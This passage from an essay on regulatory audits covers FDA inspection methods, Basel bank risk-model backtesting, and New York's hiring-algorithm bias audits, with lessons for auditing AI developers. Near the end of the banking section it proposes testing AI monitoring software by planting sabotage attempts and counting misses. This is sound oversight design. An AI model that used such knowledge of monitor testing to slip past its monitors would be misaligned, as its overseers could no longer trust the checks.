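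The districts picked the firms, which may have been better or worse than usual. The three districts may also differ from the country as a whole. *When the FDA inspector comes, what are the chances*, from RAPS, the professional body for regulatory affairs staff, warns that the national rate of official action doesn't necessarily hold in each district. Officials also classified the QSIT inspections under new draft criteria for official action, according to workshop slides in FDA's *The Quality System Inspection Technique*. If those criteria were stricter than the old ones, QSIT could have found fewer problems and still produced more cases for official action.

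It would be unfair to expect a pilot team of twelve investigators to do 1,040 inspections. At their pace, the 520 QSIT inspections alone would have taken about 150 people the same four and a half months. But the FDA was going to inspect firms anyway, so it could have drawn lots to choose which districts started using QSIT first, kept the old method in the others for a year, and compared the results.

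The FDA could have run a test with fewer people by writing mock company files, hiding a known fault in each, and giving them to investigators using either method. If the old method caught 80% of the faults, about 45 files per method would be enough to detect a one-third drop in that rate under the new method, provided that each file was an independent test. Mock files can't replace visits because they leave out the factory floor, but they show what an inspector missed, which real inspections rarely do.

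This matters even more to those now running trial audits of AI developers, because there will never be 520 frontier developers to inspect. They could remove a failed safety test from a set of release files, give the files to auditors, and count how many notice that it is missing.

### Twenty-six years in use

The FDA began using QSIT officially on 1 October 1999. In later slides, the GHTF asked, "Does QSIT work?" and answered "YES!!!", citing the hours investigators saved in the pilot and QSIT's similarity to European inspections.

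Wells became less enthusiastic about the technique. In Medtech Insight's *FDA Investigators Play Fast And Loose With Quality System Inspection Technique*, Wells and Denise Dion, who also helped write the technique, complained that many investigators didn't follow it. Wells recalled one who had the manual on the table but asked only a couple of questions before turning to complaints, a more familiar subject. Investigators with engineering backgrounds loved design and production but skimmed over corrective action, while others did the reverse. Wells knew of nobody at the FDA who checked whether investigators were following the technique.

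Jon Mullen, head of quality at the device maker Cynosure, described an inspection at a previous employer in which the investigator never looked at corrective action, the central part of QSIT. Mullen didn't mention the omission, because a firm under inspection mostly wants the inspection to end, so a supervisor can't count on firms to report what an inspector skips.

The FDA replied that investigators used QSIT in the vast majority of inspections and that officials reviewed every report. Wells and Dion had both become consultants by then, and Wells was writing a new version of QSIT for companies to use, so neither was a neutral critic. Ricki Chase, who had directed an FDA investigations branch, thought investigators should be free to depart from QSIT for good reason. An investigator who has read the 11 complaints the sampling table calls for and suspects a much bigger problem should keep reading.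 In Chase's experience, new investigators followed the manual line by line and senior ones were more likely to depart from it.

Chase is right that no manual should stop an inspector from following a lead, but that justifies adding questions, not dropping a whole area as Mullen's investigator did. The pilot couldn't have predicted this omission, because its twelve investigators were newly trained and knew colleagues were studying their reports. A supervisor should check again a few years after adopting an instrument. Drawing 50 inspection reports at random and counting how many cover every required area would take a few days.

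The QSIT pilot inspections had covered all four areas, but the FDA later introduced a short version, supposed to take two or three days, in which investigators looked at corrective action and either design or production. The 42 inspections had not tested this version, and Wells thought it was too short for investigators to find much.

The handbook's text stayed the same. Within two weeks of the launch, Wells began hearing that the handbook left things out, and it had no questions about how firms control their suppliers. Two groups had compared it with the regulation and judged the coverage adequate. They may have missed the gap because the FDA's comparison also counted subjects that investigators could reach indirectly, through links from the main areas.

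Wells also changed position on where an inspection should start. The new version has 26 points instead of 38, and more than 80% of it is bottom-up, because "anyone and everyone can write a procedure". Like Alder's minutes, procedures are quick to check and easy to produce. The pilot's clearest measure of success, hours saved, favoured a method that starts with procedures.

### The replacement

In 2024 the FDA issued a rule replacing the Quality System Regulation with one based on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. It took effect on 2 February 2026, and the FDA stopped using QSIT the same day. Investigators now follow Compliance Program 7382.850, set out in the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026).

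The program divides a firm's quality system into six areas, including outsourcing and purchasing, and adds four other legal duties, such as reporting injuries. In most inspections, the investigator must check at least one element in each area, chosen according to the risks to patients. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026) explains that a first inspection, or one before the approval of a high-risk device, must cover at least 22 named elements, or 23 if the product is sterile. It also notes that the sampling tables are gone and that investigators no longer have instructions on how many records to read.

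At Hazel, one investigator might now read five complaint files and another fifty. The FDA now largely accepts Chase's view, which has made inspections somewhat less predictable. But every routine inspection now touches all six areas, whereas the short version of QSIT left out at least one major area each time.

The FDA gave up a good chance to compare the methods. Some firms asked for a phased start, but the FDA replied in its 2024 rule that running two inspection programs at once would be inefficient and confusing. That is a reasonable administrative objection, but a fair test requires running both programs side by side. Firms had little time to study the new program, since the agency released it only three days before it took effect, as Ropes & Gray noted.

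Early results again suggest that inspectors find problems where their instrument directs them to look. Under the old system, investigators cited corrective action more often than anything else. Between February and mid-April 2026, they cited risk management most often and outsourcing second, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*. Ten weeks of data under a new regulation are limited evidence. Still, problems with outside suppliers rose near the top as soon as investigators had to look at outsourcing every time, which suggests that QSIT may have led them to miss such problems before.

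### Audit reports that inspectors left unread

For as long as QSIT was in use, investigators on routine visits did not read some of a device firm's most revealing records. These were the firm's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, in which senior managers assess how well the quality system works.

The FDA (2007) traced its policy on internal audits to the introductions to its 1978 rules for laboratory studies and its 1996 rules for medical devices. It wanted firms to conduct audits that were "candid and meaningful". A firm might audit less thoroughly or write less down if an FDA investigator could use its audit reports to find its faults. Instead of the reports, an investigator could ask for written certification that the firm had done the audits and made any required corrections. The FDA could still get the reports in litigation or with a warrant, and it kept access to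 records of product failures and manufacturing errors.

Under such a policy, an inspector on a routine visit to Alder would see only a certificate that an internal audit had taken place, even if the auditor had warned the board that the release committee never refuses anything.

The exemption for device makers ended on 2 February 2026. Most commenters on the issue had wanted to keep it, according to an extract from the rule quoted in *FDA inspections* (LeBlanc, 2024), a post on a professional forum. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a page of questions and answers, explains that manufacturers must already give these records to other regulators, so showing them to the FDA is no extra burden.

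That answers an objection about paperwork, but the old policy was meant to protect candour. The same fact does weaken the case for secrecy, because a firm that sells abroad and shows its internal audits to foreign regulators has been writing for outside readers for years. Candour is likely to fall most at firms that sell only in the United States and have never had such readers.

The change is harder to defend when it applies to old records. The FDA says investigators may review quality records from before February 2026, and it makes no exception for old audit reports. A firm that wrote a frank report in 2025, relying on the exemption, may now have to hand it over. Other supervisors could avoid this by continuing to protect reports that firms wrote while an exemption was in force. Otherwise, firms will have less reason to rely on future exemptions.

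On balance, inspectors should be able to read internal audits, because a certificate that an audit took place doesn't show what the auditor found. A supervisor can still protect candour by agreeing not to penalise a firm for a fault that it found itself and is correcting on schedule. The FDA can also now test the theory behind the 1978 policy. If audit reports from 2027 list far fewer faults than those from 2025 at the same firms, and the products have not improved, the theory was probably right.

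### Nine volunteers and no criteria

In 2017 the FDA began a more ambitious pilot for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that checks for irregular heartbeats. Developers update such software often, but the agency's legal framework dated from 1976. Under the proposed Software Precertification program, or Pre-Cert, the FDA would first appraise each company, and those that showed a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" could then get a shorter review for each product.

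The final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), is unusually frank about what went wrong. Nine companies took part, a number the FDA explains by citing the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or firms.

Nine firms were too few to show that the appraisals worked. A method that judged only 72% of companies correctly would still have about a 5% chance of getting all nine right. The firms had also volunteered for a test of excellence, so there may have been no bad ones among them.

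At first, the FDA appraised the companies without fixed criteria, because it didn't want to constrain the design too early. Staff visited the companies, asked how they worked and collected the measures they used. Drawing also on published research and public comments, the staff identified 250 measures and sorted most of the common ones into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returning to an earlier version after a faulty update). This was a good way to take stock of existing practice, but the appraisals weren't specific enough to support regulatory decisions, and the FDA struggled to combine information from different companies into a repeatable method.

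The agency learned more from figures on how well a company's processes performed than from the written procedures alone. Some companies could show only that staff followed a documented process, while more mature ones could point to a product change they had made because of the figures. An auditor of AI developers could ask for similar evidence, such as a release that the developer delayed because of a test result.

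The FDA also tried using the appraisals in product reviews. Staff re-reviewed past applications, replacing some of the usual documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. A bare statement that the company had passed could work, and so could a full report, but medium-length summaries created more questions than they resolved. A well-run company can still make a product that doesn't work, and the agency concluded that a company appraisal couldn't replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices.

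Legal limits had narrowed the trial further. The FDA could formally apply the new approach only to devices on its "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with no approved equivalent. Few of the nine companies' products qualified. Any special requirements the FDA set for one of those products would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency also couldn't make participants hand over more than existing law required.

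The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and said such a program would need new legislation. At least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. A supervisor can check its powers before it enrols anyone. The missing criteria would have been even easier to fix. If the FDA had asked all nine companies for the same twenty figures in the first year, it would have had comparable data, even if half the figures had proved useless.

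## Relying on firms' own measurements: banks' risk models

A supervisor that collects the same figures from every firm, as the FDA could have done in Pre-Cert, still has to decide whether to believe them. It could measure each firm itself, which makes the results comparable but takes staff and data it may not have. Or it could check measurements that firms make themselves. This is cheaper, and firms usually know their own business best, but a firm may gain from reporting a flattering figure.

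Supervisors require banks with greater risks to hold more capital, and shareholders generally want that capital to be small, so banks have an incentive to understate their risks. Even so, since the 1990s supervisors have let banks calculate part of the requirement with their own models.

### How banks' models entered the rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes capital standards that its members put into national law. In April 1993 it proposed a standard method for market risk, the risk of losing money when market prices move.

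Banks objected that the method gave them no credit for more accurate techniques, did too little to reward diversification and didn't fit the systems they already used, according to the Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995). They also said that measuring the same risk twice would be costly. They had a point about diversification. A bank with both shares and government bonds will often gain on one while it loses on the other, so a formula that adds the two risks together can overstate the total. More credit for diversification would also reduce the capital that banks had to hold.

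In April 1995 the Committee proposed accepting banks' own models. *Landmark development*, an article on Risk.net, calls this a "dramatic departure" from the 1993 plan. The final amendment of January 1996 let banks choose between a standard method and their own models, and was to take effect by the end of 1997 (Basel Committee, 1996).

Most of these models calculated value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a given period. If a bank has a one-day value-at-risk of €10 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than €10 million on one trading day in a hundred. Value-at-risk does not measure how far losses on those days would exceed €10 million.

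One common way to calculate value-at-risk is historical simulation. Larch works out what its present positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days. Since 1% of 500 is five, the value-at-risk is roughly the fifth-largest loss. If those 500 days were calm, the figure will be low even if markets are about to become volatile.

### Fifteen banks, one portfolio

The Committee tested the models before it accepted them. In the second half of 1994, a task force created a portfolio of about 350 positions, and fifteen banks from major economies measured its value-at-risk. They all used the same date, a ten-day period and 99% confidence, so any differences in their results had to come from the models or from how the banks had entered the positions.

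The Basel Committee called the raw results "quite disparate" and described the spread only in words. Some positions were ambiguous, and banks' methods for options varied in sophistication. After the task force allowed for both, slightly more than half of the answers were acceptably close together.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from reasonable choices. Some banks used a few months of price history, and others used several years. They also combined risks differently. Suppose a bank has a value-at-risk of €3 million for currencies, €4 million for shares and €12 million for interest rates. Adding them gives €19 million. If the bank instead assumes that the three move independently, it takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is €13 million.

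The Committee found the trial reassuring enough to go ahead, and used the results to decide which choices to restrict. Its restriction on price history was mild, since banks had to use at least one year but could use as many more as they liked. In 1995 it proposed that banks add up the risks across categories, but the final text let supervisors accept a bank's own assumptions about how the categories move together.

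### From a model's figure to a capital requirement

Banks remained free to choose their method, but the Committee set the main parameters. Banks had typically used confidence levels between 90% and 99%, and the Committee required 99%, the strict end of that range. Many banks looked only one day ahead, but the Committee required ten trading days because a bank may not be able to sell quickly in a falling market. Except for options, a bank could calculate the ten-day figure by multiplying its one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

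A bank then had to hold capital for market risk of at least the previous day's value-at-risk or the average over the past sixty trading days times a multiplier of at least 3, whichever was higher. If Larch's one-day figure stayed at €10 million, its ten-day figure would be €31.6 million and its requirement, with a multiplier of 3, would be about €95 million.

Banks disliked the multiplier, and some argued that a bank with a demonstrably accurate model should have a multiplier of one, as GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* notes. But losses exceed even a perfect 99% ten-day figure in one period in a hundred, and a trading year contains about 25 such periods. With a multiplier of one, a bank could therefore expect a loss larger than its required capital about once every four years. The multiplier had to be above one, but setting it at 3 was a judgement. The Committee's reasons were that past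 data can be a poor guide to the future, extreme losses are more common than many models assume, correlations can break down and markets can become illiquid. It admitted that most of this was hard to quantify.

### What 250 days of results can show

Supervisors also needed a way to catch banks whose models underestimated risk. Many banks already compared their forecasts with their later results, a practice called backtesting, and the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turned it into a rule. Every quarter, the bank reviews the last 250 or so trading days and counts the exceptions, or days when it lost more than its one-day value-at-risk. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average.

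| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | Nothing | Usually none |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 0.40 to 0.85, rising with each exception | Applies the increase unless the bank shows that it isn't warranted |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | Applies the increase almost automatically and investigates the model |

Seven exceptions would raise Larch's multiplier to 3.65 and its requirement from €95 million to about €115 million. In the yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound, whereas the regulator had the burden of proof for OSHA's chemical limits.

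The zones come from the binomial formula. If each day has the same probability p of an exception, independently of other days, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = [250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

A correct model has a 1% chance of an exception each day. If exceptions are independent, it has four or fewer in 250 days, which puts it in the green zone, 89.2% of the time, and five or more about 11% of the time. A model with twice the permitted exception rate, or 2% a day, still lands in the green zone 44% of the time.

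| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test catches very bad models but often misses slightly bad ones. Those misses may be tolerable, because if trading results follow the normal distribution, a model with a 2% exception rate understates value-at-risk by only about 12%, which a multiplier of 3 easily covers. The shortfall could be larger if extreme losses are more common than under a normal distribution.

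More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a supervisor that flagged any model with 16 or more exceptions would wrongly flag a correct model about 5% of the time and miss the model with the doubled rate about 15% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank has probably changed the model.

The test also has weaknesses that more data wouldn't fix. Exceptions tend to cluster when markets are in turmoil, so the days aren't independent. Supervisors base capital on the ten-day figure but test the one-day figure, because traders change their positions too much over ten days for a fair comparison. A bank that counts fee income in its daily result can hide losses that its model should have predicted. The Committee also urged banks to develop a second test, using the result they would have had if their positions had stayed fixed overnight.

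### The same holdings, three times the capital

During the 2008 crisis, some banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital these rules had required. The Committee added measures including stressed value-at-risk, which a bank calculates using prices from a period of crisis, and an incremental risk charge for defaults and downgrades. It also returned to the idea of the 1994 trial.

For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013), 15 banks measured the risk of hypothetical portfolios made up mostly of simple positions. Their lowest and highest results differed substantially, and about a quarter of the variation came from the different multipliers that supervisors had imposed.

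The second exercise, in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), covered 17 banks and more complex products. For one diversified portfolio, the implied capital requirement ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million. For another, which included the complex products, it ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so one bank would have needed about three times as much capital as another for the same holdings. Applying a multiplier of 3 to every bank didn't change that range.

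The length of the price history was again one of the main reasons banks' results varied. When the Committee recalculated value-at-risk with the same period, scaling and percentile for every bank, about a third of the variation disappeared. The Committee had known about the effect of price history since 1994 and could have set one period for all banks in 1996, though that would have meant overruling some banks that had good reasons for their choice.

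The Committee did not try to determine which bank was right, and it warned that hypothetical portfolios show only how much results could differ in practice. It also wanted some variety in the models, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. That is a good reason to accept some disagreement, but a threefold range is a lot of disagreement to accept.

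Test portfolios and backtests catch different faults. A backtest compares a model's predictions with actual results, but only for the positions the bank holds. A test portfolio compares banks with one another, so it would not reveal a mistake that all 17 had made.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) now runs such an exercise every year. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banks with their own market-risk models. The EBA ranks the banks' results for each portfolio and measures the spread as (Q3 − Q1) ÷ (Q3 + Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the results a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking.

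| Measure | Average spread | Q3 as a multiple of Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed value-at-risk | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | 2.5 |
| Implied capital (value-at-risk plus stressed value-at-risk) | About 21% | 1.5 |

The spread for value-at-risk has roughly halved since 2021, when it was 27%, although it was only 18% in 2020. The spread for the incremental risk charge is 43%, the same as in 2021. Banks can check value-at-risk against their results every day, but the incremental risk charge estimates a loss that should occur in one year out of a thousand, so they have almost nothing to check it against. This may be why only the spread for value-at-risk has narrowed since 2021.

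The annual exercise also gives supervisors an easy way to find models worth a closer look. The EBA sends national authorities a list of outliers, and the authorities ask the banks to explain them.

### What replaced value-at-risk

The Committee's new standard, adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019, bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Over 1,000 days, two trading desks might each have 15 days with a €10 million loss and ten worse days, on which one desk loses €12 million a day and the other €100 million a day. Both have a 99% value-at-risk of about €10 million, but their expected shortfalls, averaged over the worst 25 days, are €10.8 million and €46 million.

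Value-at-risk is still used in backtesting because it is easy to count the days on which a loss exceeded it. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still includes instructions for backtesting.

The Committee also limited how much a bank can gain from a low figure. Under the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), a bank's total risk-weighted assets (the figure on which its capital requirement is based) can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard methods give. If the standard methods give €100 billion and Larch's models give €60 billion, Larch must use €72.5 billion, and the supervisor doesn't have to prove that the models are wrong. But a floor works only if banks don't supply the inputs. In the second 2013 exercise, the floor for one class of complex products rested on banks' own estimates, and it varied more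 than the model results it was supposed to limit.

As of December 2026, EU banks with approved models still calculate market-risk capital from value-at-risk. The EU has postponed the new market-risk rules several times, most recently to 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). In June the European Commission adopted temporary changes to soften the rules. Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years* (2026) reports that the changes would run until the end of 2029, unless governments or the European Parliament vetoed them within six months.

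The changes include a multiplier to offset increases in capital requirements. According to *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026), a bank checks whether it qualifies by comparing its requirement under the new approaches on 31 March 2027 with its requirement under the old ones, including its old models, which the Committee decided to replace. Britain plans to introduce the standard method in 2027 and the new rules for banks' own models in 2028, while US regulators issued a new proposal only in March 2026.

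### Waiting for banks to converge

Banks got even more freedom with operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, fines, computer failures and similar events. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) begins the history with Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader hid his bets from its managers.

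Under the Basel II standard of 2004, the simplest option was to hold capital equal to 15% of average gross income over three years. A bank could instead apply to use the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which meant building its own model to estimate the annual loss it would exceed in only one year in a thousand. The Committee required four kinds of input: the bank's own past losses, losses at other banks, imagined scenarios, and indicators of business conditions and controls. It let banks decide how to combine them.

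The Basel Committee deliberately left the measurement method open because the discipline was young and it didn't want to fix a method too early. In the Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2006), a group of supervisors catalogued banks' practices without judging them, but expected the range to narrow as supervisors agreed on what was unacceptable. *AMA diversity surprises experts*, a news report at the time, described "a near total lack of consensus" among firms.

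In 2008 the supervisors surveyed 42 banks for the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009). They saw progress in many areas but found a "wide and diverse" range of practice. Banks differed in how large a loss had to be before they recorded it and in whether they subtracted money they had recovered. They also differed widely in the formula they used for the size of losses.

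That last choice can matter more than everything else. To test another method, Peters and colleagues simulated a hypothetical large bank with about ten severe losses a year. When they raised one parameter, the spread of those losses on a logarithmic scale, from 2.5 to 2.8, the average annual loss rose by 43%, from €769 million to €1.1 billion. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss nearly tripled, from €14.6 billion to €42 billion.

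In ten years, such a bank would collect about 100 severe losses. That would let it estimate the parameter to within roughly 0.35 either way, so it couldn't reliably tell 2.5 from 2.8. Its supervisor couldn't determine the right value by backtesting either, because a correct model would produce one exception in a thousand years.

The surveys gave banks little reason to change. In 2009 the supervisors assured banks with an approved AMA model that the findings would not affect their approval. By then each bank had paid for its own system, and a bank whose model gave a low figure would have been worse off adopting one that gave a higher figure.

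In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed removing the AMA because its complexity and the variety of models had made capital ratios harder to compare and less credible. According to *Op risk capital fight a limp political thriller*, members were split roughly evenly, with the French and German authorities in favour of banks using their own models. The Committee published the final package, *Basel III*, in December 2017, with reducing excessive variability as a key objective. The Institute of Operational Risk reported that a single formula would replace the AMA and the simpler approaches from January 2022, but the Committee later postponed this by a year because of the pandemic.

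### Whether own models were worth it

Defenders of banks' own models argue that a common formula can produce figures that are comparable across banks but wrong. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years at banks whose risks never changed, and found that under the formula proposed in 2016, a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next. They wanted to keep the AMA and standardise the models within it. The Committee dropped the formula's extra weight on the largest losses before adopting it, so the result doesn't directly apply to the final version.

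The older simple approaches are better evidence for the defenders. During and after the 2008 crisis, operational losses became more frequent and more severe, but the capital these approaches required stayed the same or fell because it depended on income. The EU has since chosen a version of the new formula that ignores a bank's past losses, so a bank that halves its fraud losses must still hold the same amount of capital.

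Letting banks use their own models probably did improve their risk management. Banks had to keep databases of their losses, calculate value-at-risk every day and explain their exceptions. But the Committee's surveys of operational risk covered only banks that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it, so they can't show how much more those banks improved than others. A bank can also use a model to run its business even if its supervisor doesn't use that model to set capital, although some banks would no doubt spend less on a model that didn't affect their capital requirements.

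Relying on a firm's own risk figure is much easier to justify when results arrive often enough to show whether the figure is too low. Supervisors get about 250 results a year for market risk, and even then banks' figures differed by a factor of three where the Committee had left modelling choices to them. Supervisors had no comparable test for operational risk, so the benefits of using banks' own models were too small to justify making their figures less comparable. Supervisors could have prescribed the price history for market risk and the loss formula for operational risk, checked every model on a common portfolio, and kept a standard calculation as a minimum.

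To make a forecast that others can backtest, an AI developer would have to specify a probability, an event, a period and a model version in advance, and keep the evaluation logs so that someone else could count the events. A forecast of "very low risk" can't be backtested, because no result could contradict it. The developer could instead forecast, for example, that its monitoring software will miss no more than 1% of the sabotage attempts that auditors plant in June. Auditors would then have an advantage over bank supervisors, because they can create more cases. If they planted 2,500 independent attempts and flagged the forecast at 34 or more misses, they would fail to flag it less than 1% of the time when the true miss rate was 2%, and would flag a correct forecast at most about 5% of the time. Catastrophes, like one-in-a-thousand-year losses, are too rare to backtest directly, so auditors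 could backtest only the frequent events on which a catastrophe forecast depends, such as failures of the monitoring software.

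## The first legally required audits of algorithms: hiring tools in New York and platforms in the EU

Hiring software can assess thousands of applicants a year, and a large social network handles far more complaints. Auditors therefore have plenty of results to check, unlike supervisors checking a bank's estimate of a loss expected once in a thousand years. New York City and the European Union were among the first to make such audits compulsory. The city's drafters took a ratio and a set of categories from US employment law, while auditors in the EU took many of their benchmarks from the platforms they were auditing.

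### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

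The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a retailer called Maple uses a tool to pick applicants for interviews. The tool picks 200 of 400 men (50%) and 126 of 300 women (42%). The ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84, and the ratio for men is 1.

The ratio comes from the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on selecting employees. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Maple's ratio of 0.84 is just above that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

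New York City adopted the ratio but not the threshold. Maple could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, although anyone suing it under another discrimination law could use that ratio as evidence.

The city also took its categories from an existing form, the EEO-1, which the EEOC has used since 1966 to collect figures on workers' race, ethnicity and sex. The form applies to private employers with at least 100 employees, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements* (2026). The city's rules require ratios for the categories on the form and for combinations of them, such as Asian women. Large employers already knew these categories, but the form doesn't cover age or disability, so the audits don't either.

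Habit was one reason for the gap, but *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had also helped to narrow the law. Local Law 144 audits don't have to test for age bias, which looks especially unfortunate because the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved software that rejected all older applicants.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This share can differ greatly from the share the employer interviews. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, both ratios are 1. But if Maple interviews only the top 200, and 150 of those are men, the interview ratio for women is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33.

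The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) points out that the ratio also doesn't show whether a tool can identify good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would probably have excellent ratios if enough people applied.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Local Law 144 applies only if an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Employers that use the same software differently can therefore have different duties, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

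In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

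The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have posted an audit that the students couldn't find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. Some employers publish an audit but still dispute the law's scope. The accounting firm PwC posted its ratios in *Independent bias audit* (2026) but reserved the right to argue that the law didn't cover its tool.

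An employer with a poor ratio also has a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

### What the published audits leave out

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from 13 reports, only nine were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits collected through November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8.

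The two results conflict less than they appear to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. An audit can include 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If 2.3% of all ratios were low, as in the smaller study, and the low ones were scattered at random, about 40% of such audits would contain at least one.

A bigger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose another 300 people applied to Maple without stating their sex, and the tool picked 90 of them. Maple's published ratio for women would be 0.84 whether these people were men or women. Counting them would lower the ratio to 0.72 if they were all women. If they were all men, the tool would have picked men slightly less often than women.

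Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits that gave the number of missing applicants. Under the most extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could have been.

Under the city's rules, auditors must use "historical data", meaning records from real use of the tool, but may use test data if there isn't enough. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats real people.

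The rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors have partly filled this gap by using a familiar report format. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), the auditor gives an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing, much as in a SOC 2 report, and notes that generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms don't yet exist.

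### How the city checked the audits

The city department that enforces the law noticed few of these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. City reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

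The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted audits, so the Comptroller's 17 findings don't show how many other employers should have posted an audit and didn't.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to test the system, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

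The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it refused to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints. That leaves the biggest gap open, since applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. The city could start cheaply by sending 100 large employers a short questionnaire each year asking which tools they use and how.

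### What changed in 2026

A New York City Council law, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a further study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

Connecticut borrowed from Local Law 144 but left out its central requirement. From October 2027, employers there must tell people about automated tools and the data those tools use, but they won't need a bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may consider an employer's own bias testing if someone sues.

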